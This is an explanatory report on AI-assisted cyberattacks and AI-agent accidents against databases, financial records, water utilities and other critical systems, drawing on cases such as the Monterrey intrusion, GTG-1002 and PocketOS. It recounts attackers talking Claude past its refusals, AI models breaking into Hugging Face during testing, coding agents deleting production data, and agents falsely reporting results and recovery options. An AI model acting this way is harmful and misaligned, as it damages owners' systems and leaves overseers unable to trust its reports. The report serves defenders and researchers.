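# AI-assisted cyberattacks on databases, financial records, industrial control systems and railways

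## Critical systems and the kinds of damage they can suffer

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to enter, disrupt or alter a computer system without its owner's permission. Attackers now use artificial intelligence for parts of this work. Some ask a language model, a program that produces text and code on request, to write software for them. Others hand more of the job to an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal, choosing each action based on the result of the last. Organisations also run AI agents on their own systems for ordinary office and engineering work, and an agent with that access can do damage with no attacker involved.

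The systems at stake fall into four groups. A database is an organised store of records, such as a water company's customer accounts, together with the software that other programs use to read and change them. A financial ledger records payments and balances. It is usually stored in a database too, but banks, customers and suppliers keep their own records of the same transactions, so accountants can check the ledger against those records for differences, a process called reconciliation. An industrial control system consists of the controllers, operator screens and software that run a physical process such as water treatment or steelmaking. Rail control uses similar equipment to set signals and points (the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another). It includes an interlocking, a system that blocks conflicting settings.

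### Office networks and machine networks

Databases and ledgers belong to an organisation's IT network, along with its office computers and servers. Industrial and rail control systems are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), written for the US standards agency NIST, sets out the differences between IT and OT. Most of them arise because OT has physical effects.

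Staff often cannot restart a misbehaving controller in the middle of a continuous process as they would an office server, and OT owners have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while OT equipment commonly lasts 10 to 15, so much of it runs software that the vendor no longer fixes. Many older OT systems lack encryption, error logging or even password protection, and some have too little memory to add them later. For IT, Stouffer and colleagues put the confidentiality and integrity of data first. For OT, the usual order is human safety, then integrity and availability, then confidentiality.

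Operational technology (OT) used to be more separate from IT. Early OT systems were isolated and used their own specialised hardware and protocols. Owners later connected them to the corporate network, and often to the internet, so that managers could see production data and engineers could make repairs remotely. An intruder who gets into the office network may therefore be able to reach the plant's control systems.

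The intruder would find a control loop there. A sensor measures some physical property, such as the level of water in a tower, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a set point, the target that an operator has chosen, then computes a correction and commands an actuator, here the motor of a well pump, to carry it out. The water level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. Stouffer and colleagues give cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and commands pumps, valves or motors.

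SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the software operators use to monitor and command many PLCs from one place. It collects readings at fixed intervals (Stouffer and colleagues give 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and sends out new set points when an operator or a rule calls for them. In their rail example, SCADA gathers the status of trains, signals, traction power and ticket machines, and it can order a train to stop before it enters a flooded or occupied stretch of track.

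Because a PLC holds its own program, losing the supervisory software does not necessarily stop the pump. StateScoop reported that staff at the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, found ransomware (software that locks data so that attackers can demand payment) on the SCADA system. They used manual procedures, including reading gauges by eye, for about 16 hours until they had a replacement server, and the city said the water was safe throughout. But if an intruder alters a PLC's program, the PLC will also keep running the altered version after the intruder has left. Even a PLC with a correct program will issue the wrong command if its sensor reading is false.

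### Availability, integrity and control

Availability means that a system or its data can be used when needed. Integrity means that data or commands have not been changed without authority. An attack can destroy either one, on an office network or in a plant. A third kind of damage, loss of control over a physical process, is possible only where computers run machinery.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attackers' techniques called ATT&CK. The list of impacts in its separate edition for industrial control systems divides this third kind of damage further. Denial of control temporarily prevents operators from reaching the controls, though the process may continue, perhaps not in the state they want. Loss of control is sustained, and operators cannot issue commands even after the interference has subsided. In manipulation of control, the attacker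 issues the commands.

Attacks on control systems can damage equipment and injure people, as two old cases that did not involve AI show. MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020) cites a 2014 German government report on a targeted attack at a steel mill. Control components and then entire installations broke down, and a blast furnace shut down in an uncontrolled way, causing heavy damage. MITRE's *Manipulation of Control* (2020) describes an attack on the tram system in Łódź, Poland, in which a student sent false commands with a remote control device. Four trams derailed, and twelve people were injured in the emergency stops.

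MITRE also distinguishes control of a process from the operator's view of it. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) notes that operators can lose sight of a physical process while it keeps running normally. This is a loss of availability, and it is easy to notice because a blank screen prompts somebody to check the machine. Manipulation of view is a loss of integrity and seems considerably worse, because the screen still shows a plausible picture and nobody has a reason to check. According to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure*, a legal briefing, an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes actual attacks in which the attackers altered controller programs, falsified operator displays and disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so that unsafe conditions arose without any warning to the operators. The kinds of damage can therefore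 overlap, since in that case a loss of integrity in the controller's program led to a loss of control over the process.

Data theft, a common aim of intrusions, differs from all of these because the thief copies the records and leaves the originals in place, so the system keeps working and there is nothing to restore. The harm is a loss of confidentiality, which no backup can undo. MITRE lists theft of operational information separately and observes that attackers may want it for later operations, so a theft can be preparation for sabotage. One intrusion can also both steal data and disrupt service. TechRadar's *One of world's largest water utility companies hit by ransomware attack* describes an attack on a division of the utility company Veolia North America in which the attackers took some personal data and the company took servers offline, which delayed customers' online payments. A headline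 about a "breach" at a utility doesn't make clear whether data was stolen, service was disrupted, or both, or whether the attackers could have controlled a pump.

### One water utility, three intrusions

If an intruder gets into a small water utility and deletes the billing records, the billing staff notice first, probably the same day, when their software returns errors or empty accounts. Customers notice soon after, when they cannot pay. Water keeps flowing because the pumps do not depend on the accounts. The utility can restore the records from a backup or, if that fails, rebuild them from evidence that survives elsewhere.

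Middletown, Ohio, had to do something close to this after an outage, although nobody has shown that the attackers deleted anything. A cyberattack in mid-August 2025 stopped the city's water billing until mid-January 2026. According to Journal-News' *Sticker shock*, the attack had not affected the meters or the devices that transmit their readings, so the city subtracted each customer's last reading from the current one and billed the difference. Residents who received several months' charges at once questioned the amounts, and the city gave them until the end of August 2026 to pay. Subtraction shows how much water a household used over the whole gap but not in each month, and the utility still needs payment records to determine who had already paid.

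Sometimes the missing data belongs to another company. *Ransomware Attack at Payment Platform Provider BridgePay Causes Disruptions at Water Utilities*, from WaterISAC, the American water sector's body for sharing security information, describes customers in several places who could not pay their bills because BridgePay was down. Wichita, Kansas, restored its payment service while BridgePay's system was still offline, after a supplier built a way around it.

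If an intruder changes a few records but deletes nothing, no error appears. A customer who is billed too much may complain when the bill arrives, weeks or months later. If the bill is too low, quite possibly nobody will report it, and the discrepancy will remain until an accountant finds it.

How long a false entry lasts depends on which record the intruder changed. A household that uses 12 units per billing period might have meter readings of 500, 512 and 524 at the end of three successive periods. If an intruder changes the stored 512 to 506, one bill covers 6 units and the next covers 18. The total is correct again after the second bill because the meter is a separate record that the intruder didn't change. If the intruder instead marks an unpaid bill as paid, later meter readings won't reveal the false entry, and only a comparison with the bank's records will.

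Falsified records are harder to repair than deleted ones, even though far less data is lost. Staff must first find out which records are false and when they were changed. Every backup made since then contains the false entries, and restoring an older one erases the genuine payments recorded after it was made.

The billing incidents described above were outages, and silent alteration of water bills remains hypothetical. The lack of reported cases is weak reassurance, since a successful alteration would not have generated a report. In OT, however, a case of alteration has been documented. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public warning from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, mentions an organisation that discovered altered controller programs after it noticed that the logic differed between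 several of its sites. Comparison would expose an altered ledger in much the same way. The agencies also advise operators to check a backup for malicious logic before they load it.

In the third version, the intruder stops a pump, as happened in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, on 27 July 2026. A water operator found the pump was not working, and crews took the treatment plant offline while they looked for the cause. The Bond Buyer's *Municipal water systems are hit by wave of cyberattacks* quotes the mayor as saying the town caught the problem "almost immediately". Residents used stored water, and the city asked them to use less of it. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* reports that workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours.

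In such a case, the time operators have depends on how much water is stored. If a tank holds 200,000 litres and a town draws 50,000 an hour (invented figures), they have four hours, or eight if residents comply with a request to halve consumption. Once the tank runs low, pressure falls, and the FBI and EPA warn that untreated groundwater could then seep into the pipes. If an intruder also falsified the display, the operators would lose part of the four hours before anyone knew there was a problem.

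Braham was one of more than 30 Minnesota water systems hit that week, and some elsewhere in the country fared worse. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI, with effects including lost pressure and flooding. CISA (2026) reported that attackers had locked operators out of their own controllers, and that some utilities had to issue boil-water notices or operate manually for a sustained period. It told operators to keep a known clean copy of each controller's program, which they need for a lasting repair after manual control has restored the flow of water. The overall severity of the attacks is less clear. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems in July and no significant disruption at any of them, which is consistent with the boil-water notices only if "significant"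 is defined narrowly. The FBI and EPA found that the outcome for each utility depended largely on what the affected controller did (some only monitored equipment, others ran it) and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

### What the AI did

Nobody has publicly attributed the July attacks on water utilities to AI, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). The attacks are evidence about pumps and exposed controllers rather than about AI. AI can play very different roles in an incident, and we can infer little from evidence of one role about the others.

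Attackers may use language models to write their tools. In August 2026, five US agencies warned of a campaign against a widely used family of industrial controllers. According to WaterISAC's summary of the warning, *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), the attackers were scouting American installations and building up their capabilities with AI-generated attack scripts disguised as monitoring software. By this account, people planned the campaign and used AI to write code for it. The summary describes preparation but no physical effect yet.

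An AI agent may instead carry out most of an intrusion while a person directs it. The closest real case involving OT is an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations, reported by the industrial security company Dragos in May 2026. The attacker used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's model Claude, to map the victims' networks, and the AI identified a management interface at a water utility as a route towards OT. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. According to Help Net Security, Dragos judged that the AI invented no new attack but reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target and plan the approach. Dragos sells protection for industrial networks and so has a commercial interest in the threat, though finding no evidence of access does not serve that interest.

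Planning an attack is also far short of carrying one out. Frenos, another security vendor, had ten models plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the best commercial models produced workable plans about nine times in ten. Frenos stressed, however, that it had not shown AI choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction.

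Finally, an AI agent may cause damage that nobody asked for. The NIST list of threats to OT by Stouffer and colleagues includes accidental threats as well as hostile ones. Its examples of accidents are human errors, such as an operator typing 100 instead of 10 as a set point, or an engineer changing the live plant thinking it is the test copy. An AI agent with permission to change set points or delete records can make the same mistakes, possibly faster than a person can step in. An agent that works around a restriction to finish its task is hard to place on this list, because it acts like an intruder although no person intended harm.

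The water utility would restore its deleted billing records the same way whether an intruder or its own agent had deleted them, but the investigation would differ. After a break-in, staff can look for a stolen password or an unfamiliar connection. If the agent deleted the records by mistake, the logs will show an authorised account using permissions that somebody had deliberately given it.

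## How an AI agent moves from first access to a critical system

An intruder usually gets in through something ordinary, such as a web server or an employee's account, while critical systems such as the billing database or the plant's controllers are deeper in the network. To reach them, the intruder maps the network, collects passwords, moves from one compromised machine to others (called lateral movement), works out which system is valuable and tries to get into it. If the target is a pump or a railway signal, the intruder also has to cross from the IT network into the operational technology (OT) network, which controls physical equipment.

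Much of this work is reading output and deciding what to try next, which suits an AI agent. The agent runs a scan, picks a machine from the results, tries something, reads the error message and tries something else. A skilled person works the same way but more slowly, and has to look up unfamiliar products.

The Mexican intrusion described earlier, in which AI pointed an attacker towards OT, shows these stages in some detail. The attacker got into the IT network of Monterrey's water and drainage utility in January 2026, during a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. In late February, researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, recovered a large collection of material from the campaign. They asked Dragos to study the part about the water utility. For *AI in the Breach*, Dragos analysts examined more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.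 Such files are good evidence of what the attacker attempted, but weaker evidence of what happened inside the utility.

The unidentified attacker used two companies' models for different jobs. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and deployed the tools, responding to the attacker's prompts throughout. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and turned it into structured reports in Spanish.

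### First access

People still choose the targets in the attacks that investigators have documented. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The operators entered a target into a software framework they had built, which then used Claude to attack it. In one sequence, Claude examined the target's systems, found a flaw and wrote code to exploit it. After a person approved, Claude broke in and began listing the services inside. Claude's work took one to four hours, and the person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the break-in.

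Many intruders don't need to exploit a software flaw because they already have a working password or access key. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. Most of their intrusions began with compromised credentials. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for keys that developers had left inside. Ordinary software can do this search, so AI probably helps more with building the search tool quickly and making sense of whatever a stolen key gives access to.

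The attacker must also get the model to comply. GTG-1002's operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. The attacker in Mexico posed as a bug hunter, someone companies pay to report flaws. According to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, Claude at first resisted and treated instructions to delete logs as a warning sign, but the attacker eventually persuaded it.

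Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* summarises Gambit's study of a later case, in which a suspected ransomware operator used Claude in intrusions into six organisations in late June 2026. During one intrusion, Claude stopped because it recognised a live production system whose owner had not confirmed any authorisation. The operator opened a new session, claimed to have permission and repeated the request, and Claude complied. Refusals delayed these attackers but did not stop them. However, investigators learn about attacks that went ahead, so the record would not include anyone who gave up after a refusal.

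### Mapping the network

Once inside the Monterrey utility's IT network, the attacker told Claude to gather intelligence across it, and Claude listed the machines and services it could find. GTG-1002 did the same on a larger scale. Anthropic reports that in one successful compromise, Claude mapped the complete internal network and identified the high-value systems, including databases. It also catalogued hundreds of services at other targets, working on several at a time and keeping a separate record for each target.

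To move from first access to a critical system, an agent needs scanning tools and somewhere to keep notes, since a new language model session starts without the findings of the last one. GTG-1002's framework used mostly open-source security tools and stored the state of each campaign so that work could resume days later. A Chinese-speaking group described in Anthropic's 2026 report saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions for the same purpose.

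Claude also gave GTG-1002's operators false information. It said it had obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every result, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

An agent can tell that a password is wrong when the login fails. If it exaggerates the importance of a document or server, nothing fails, so the mistake can go unnoticed until someone who knows the subject checks it.

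### Credentials and lateral movement

Networks store many credentials where programs can read them, because programs have to log in to one another. An intruder who controls one machine can search it for passwords, keys and tokens and try them elsewhere. Each machine the intruder gets into this way may hold more credentials, so the search can be repeated there. In GTG-1002, the operators approved this stage, and Claude then collected credentials and worked out which services each one opened. The operators reviewed what it had collected and decided whether to enter particularly sensitive systems.

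At Monterrey, Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for the work that follows a break-in. It had 49 modules, including some for collecting credentials, reading databases and moving between machines, all based on publicly known techniques. When something failed, Claude revised the program. A second program, for controlling compromised machines remotely, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos estimates that AI compressed days or weeks of such development into hours. That seems plausible, but Dragos is comparing the intrusion with what analysts would expect from a human attacker, and nobody ran the same intrusion without AI.

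This stage can be very quick. Anthropic reports that in one compromise, ShinyHunters affiliates used a single stolen developer token to gain full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours.

Most attackers don't use AI this way, however. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The holders of 574 accounts (69%) used Claude to develop tools such as malware, which is also the role of AI described in the August 2026 warning about industrial controllers. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. The figure for lateral movement may be somewhat low, because an attacker can have Claude write a program and then run it where Anthropic can't see it.

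Guru and colleagues also see a shift towards work inside live networks. They gave each account a risk score, and the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score measures how concerning Anthropic found the misuse and does not predict whether an attack would succeed. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

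Agents can do unintended damage on live networks. One victim of the ransomware operator in Gambit's study was an Australian energy utility. Claude tried to change the settings of the utility's firewall, the device that controls which connections may pass. When the attempts failed, Claude downloaded the firewall's whole configuration, edited it and uploaded the new version. After that, nobody could reach the firewall, which the attacker had apparently not intended. Help Net Security lists this among the AI's errors. An outage also tends to bring an engineer to the device, which an intruder who is still copying data would presumably want to avoid.

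### Recognising the gateway to OT

While mapping the Monterrey network, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway and a SCADA management platform. The gateway passes data between the plant and the office network, and staff use the platform through a web page. The attacker had not asked about industrial equipment and, in Dragos' judgement, had no meaningful knowledge of it. Claude recognised what the server was for, rated it a valuable target because it was part of critical infrastructure, and recommended making it a priority. This happened within hours of the attacker gaining access to the IT network.

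The attacker had ordered a broad survey of the network, and Claude noticed something in the results that the attacker had not thought to ask for. Claude's action was "unprompted" only in that sense, since it did not go looking for a water plant on its own. It is perhaps unsurprising that Claude noticed it, because a model trained on a vast amount of text knows the names and purposes of many products, including industrial ones.

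Claude can also help an attacker identify important databases. The ransomware operator asked it which of one victim's databases mattered most, and Claude pointed to the live production database and the store of client documents. The operator already had access to both but needed an explanation of what they were.

Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* draws a further conclusion from the Monterrey case. Far more attackers understand office networks than industrial ones. A thief looking for tax records might once have passed an industrial gateway without recognising it. If an agent identifies the gateway and researches a way in, some of those thieves may try it. This seems to be the strongest reason to treat a failed attempt at one utility as important.

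### Trying to cross into OT

Claude examined the gateway's login page and found that it asked for a single password. It studied the vendor's documentation and other public material, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them on the page automatically. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that both rounds of attempts failed. The attacker then went back to stealing data from other systems. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had gained even a view into the plant.

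Even with the right password, the attacker's options would have depended on how the utility had set up the gateway. An intruder who can send commands also has to know how they will affect the water.

WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) agrees with Dragos that AI reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed but supplied no new industrial technique. WaterISAC told its members that AI enables more people to target OT and shortens the time between the first break-in and a possible effect on operations, but that such attacks were not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated.

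In the Monterrey case, Claude identified the gateway and researched it for someone who, as far as Dragos can tell, could not have done so alone. This is solid evidence that Claude supplied knowledge the attacker lacked, but only up to the login page. The intrusion ended there, so it doesn't show whether Claude would also have supplied the knowledge to operate the plant. Experimenters have tested agents on simulated networks and real controllers to find out, and those tests are better evidence on that point.

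Dragos, which sells monitoring, also argues that firewalls, network separation and password changes remain necessary but that organisations increasingly need to monitor their industrial networks too. In this case, as far as anyone can tell, an ordinary preventive measure was enough, because the guessed passwords did not open the page. A utility that had kept the vendor's standard password might well have fared worse.

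### The wider Mexican campaign

Gambit describes the whole campaign mainly as theft. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* reports Gambit's finding that a single attacker targeted nine government agencies and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records. Dragos counts 11 government organisations and, separately, the water utility. SC Media reports that the attacker exploited 20 security flaws that Claude had identified and stole data including voter lists, civil registry files and nearly 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute have dismissed the reported breach.

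A security start-up and public bodies dispute the size of the theft. The start-up gains customers from alarming findings, and the public bodies have an obvious reason to deny a breach. The account of the water utility depends less on who is right, because it rests on Dragos' reading of the scripts rather than on the number of stolen records.

Accounts of the campaign also differ on what the human attacker did. In a VentureBeat interview repeated by Security Affairs, Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said that Claude produced thousands of detailed reports with ready-made plans, including which internal system the operator should attack next and which credentials to use. In his account, a person acted on Claude's advice. The security writer Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, quotes a press report that Claude itself executed thousands of commands on government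 networks. Both accounts may be accurate for different parts of the campaign, which lasted about three months. Dragos' description of Claude as the main technical executor fits the account Schneier quotes. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved.

The accounts also differ, though less, on how the attackers used the GPT models. Dragos says the attackers used them to analyse what Claude had collected. Security Affairs says the attackers turned to ChatGPT when Claude stopped being helpful, and asked it how to move deeper into the network and organise the stolen credentials. If that is right, Claude's refusal did little good because the attackers could switch to another company's model.

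The activity, or something closely related to it, seems to have continued. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked a campaign that affected a transport organisation, Mexican federal ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador, and whose infrastructure was still running in June 2026. During an intrusion in April, the attacker repeatedly failed to copy files that hold a network's passwords and tried a series of numbered scripts, each correcting the one before. Unit 42 takes this trial and error as a sign that a language model wrote the scripts. The pattern alone would be weak evidence, because people number their scripts too, but Unit 42 also found a chat interface for language models on a server that the attackers used. AI had helped the attackers get past technical problems, but they had left the chat interface exposed to the internet.

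### How much of the work the agent does

GTG-1002 is the case in which an AI developer has estimated how much of the work the agent did. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own, based on the volume and pace of requests, which peaked at several per second, too fast for a person to have typed them. The operators targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful.

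People still made the critical decisions in the campaign. They chose the targets and persuaded Claude to take part. They approved the move from examining a system to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take and keep. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign.

This percentage depends heavily on what is counted. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. The human share of the time was therefore between a little over 1% (five minutes against six hours) and 14% (20 minutes against two hours). Neither figure includes the weeks or months that may have gone into preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in the trade publication CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign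 still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework, which was the hardest part. Klein thinks the same operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI. His account suggests that AI multiplied the output of skilled people but did not yet replace their skill.

Outside specialists disagreed about how much Anthropic had shown. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that could help other organisations recognise the same attacker. He also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing defences can detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with partners. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really accelerated, how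 often people had to step in or how reliable the output was.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of tool odd because Chinese state hackers have their own private models and an American company was likely to notice their activity. She suspected that they wanted Washington to see what they could do. Klein cited infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese state operations, and said he could not disclose all of the evidence.

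Beaumont's point that the techniques were familiar weakens Anthropic's account less than it might seem, because Anthropic's own report describes an operation built almost entirely from open-source tools. The dispute is over how much the agent added to those tools, and the details Easterly asked for would settle it. Anthropic is also the only source for this account, and it has a commercial interest because it sells the model and recommends Claude to defenders in the same report. The Mexican case provides some independent evidence, since Gambit and Dragos worked from recovered files without relying on Anthropic's account of what Claude had done.

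By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, helped by free software that reproduces much of its framework. One ShinyHunters affiliate used agents for nearly all the work of collecting over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. At an energy company, operators from the same collective claimed that they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, but they are extortionists, so their claim is weak evidence. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what a typical attacker does. The 6.5% figure for lateral movement is probably closer to typical misuse up to March 2026.

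In 2026, AI agents also gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing, with no attacker directing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges the main case, in which OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations in July compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also broke into real systems during testing.

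## Deleting, encrypting and altering databases

A business uses its production database for live operations, while its developers test changes on separate copies. Database software has built-in protections against crashes, broken disks and people without an account, but these protections do very little to stop a harmful command from an account that has permission to run it. An intruder with a stolen administrator's password has access to such an account, and an AI agent that the company has deployed may too.

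### What the built-in protections cover

Every person or program logs in to a database with an account, and the database checks each command against that account's permissions. A water utility's website might use an account that can read bills and record payments but can't delete customer records, while an administrator's account can delete everything. These checks keep out people without an account and limit the damage an ordinary account can do, but they can't establish who is actually using an account or whether a command makes sense.

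A database transaction groups steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. For example, moving £40 of credit from one water account to another means subtracting 40 from the first balance and adding 40 to the second. Without a transaction, a power cut between the two steps would make the money disappear. Many databases also enforce rules about how records fit together, such as requiring every bill to belong to an existing customer, but a bill for the wrong amount doesn't break these rules.

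The database also keeps a log of changes, which it uses after a crash to restore finished transactions and undo unfinished ones. With an older backup and every log entry since then, administrators can also rebuild the database as it stood at a chosen moment, such as a minute before somebody deleted a table. The log can therefore help reverse a valid command, as long as the account that issued it could not also delete the log and the backup.

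A replica is a second copy of the database on another machine. It receives every change, often within a second, and can take over if the first machine fails.

An agent with an administrator's account can delete a database's payments table even when the permission check, transactions, log and replica all work as designed. The permission check passes because administrators may delete tables. The transaction finishes, so the whole table is deleted. The log records the deletion as a completed change, so the table will still be missing if the server crashes and restarts. The replica receives the same change and deletes its own copy.

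A false value spreads in the same way. If the agent changes a payment from £30 to £300, the replica soon holds £300 too, so comparing the two copies shows no difference. Some organisations keep one replica several hours behind, which helps if somebody notices the problem before the change reaches that replica.

An intruder who controls the machine a database runs on doesn't need a database account. The database keeps its records in ordinary files on a disk, which the intruder can delete or encrypt directly. Most ransomware works on files in this way.

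### How soon anyone notices, and what repair takes

Staff notice a deletion quickly, as in the example of the water utility's billing records. They then need a backup to restore the database, and preferably the log entries made since that backup to recover later changes. Without those entries, a company that backs up every midnight and loses its database at 3 p.m. has to reconstruct 15 hours of records from emails, receipts and other systems.

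Encryption for ransom is at least as easy to notice, because the attacker leaves a ransom note. The right key would restore all of the scrambled data, but without it the victim needs a backup. Paying for the key only works if the attacker kept it. If not, the ransomware has the same effect as a wiper, which is malicious software designed to destroy data permanently.

Silent alteration takes longer to notice than deletion or encryption, and by then the unaltered backups may be gone. Suppose a company keeps daily backups for 30 days, an intruder changes 200 of its 100,000 payment records, and an accountant spots the first false one on day 45. No backup from before the change is left. The log may still list the intruder's changes if the company has kept it that long, but they will be mixed in with thousands of genuine ones, and the company can tell them apart only by using outside evidence such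 as bank records.

Alteration is also harder for the attacker. Anyone with enough permission can delete a table without understanding it, but a profitable false entry has to be in the right record and look normal. An agent that can read how a database is organised might make this easier. Most documented cases involving agents so far have been deletion, encryption or theft.

### Coding agents that deleted production data

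In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted data from the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, during his 12-day experiment with the agent. In a reply quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". By his account, the agent was working in development, where mistakes are supposed to be harmless, but was able to delete live data.

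The agent also gave Lemkin wrong information about the damage. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, it said that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases and that the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, but if he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or did not know what recovery options existed.

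Replit then began to separate development databases from production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Masad also promised a refund and an investigation. He acknowledged complaints about the "code freeze", a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. An agent told about a freeze still has permission to make changes, so separating the databases protects production data more directly.

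The best-documented case of 2026 involved PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its backups with one request to the cloud provider Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find the records of customers who had come to collect cars.

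TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains how an error that should have stayed in staging, the test copy of the system, reached live data. The agent had an access token (a kind of password for programs) whose broad permissions also covered production. The hosting company Railway let a single request erase a storage volume without confirmation. The backups might have helped after a bad software update, but they were on the same volume as the live data, so deleting the volume erased them too.

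PocketOS at first had to rebuild what it could by hand. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later recovered the data, so early headlines about a permanent loss are out of date. Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, which gives customers time to reverse a mistake.

Most of the details come from the founder, Jer Crane, who blamed the systems around the model more than the model. He had an obvious reason to blame his suppliers, since his own company had given the agent its access, but Railway's change of policy partly supports his complaint. The confession in the title of his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, is an explanation that the agent wrote afterwards. It is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation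 on request whether or not it is true. An engineer can, however, check the token and the location of the backups.

Antipov (2026) describes a third case, with a worse outcome, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame': how an AI reported its mistake"). A developer had given Claude Opus 5 unrestricted permissions, and the model mistook the production environment for the test one and destroyed the database. Backups restored only part of the data.

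The same thing can happen to files outside a database. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season of television.

### From accidents to attacks

These accidents show that excessive permissions can lead to serious damage even when nobody exploits a software flaw, steals a password or writes malicious code. At PocketOS, the agent needed only one request, which would also have worked for an intruder with the same token.

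These cases do not show that an outsider could have obtained that token, because in each one the owner had given the agent its access. They are also weak evidence of how often agents delete data, because they became public only after owners complained or journalists took an interest, and nobody has published a count of the agents that do similar work without incident.

PocketOS lost its backups only because they were on the same volume as the live data. A deliberate attacker would also look for backups stored elsewhere, which is probably why several of the ransomware cases described below include a search for backup systems.

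### Extortion without encryption

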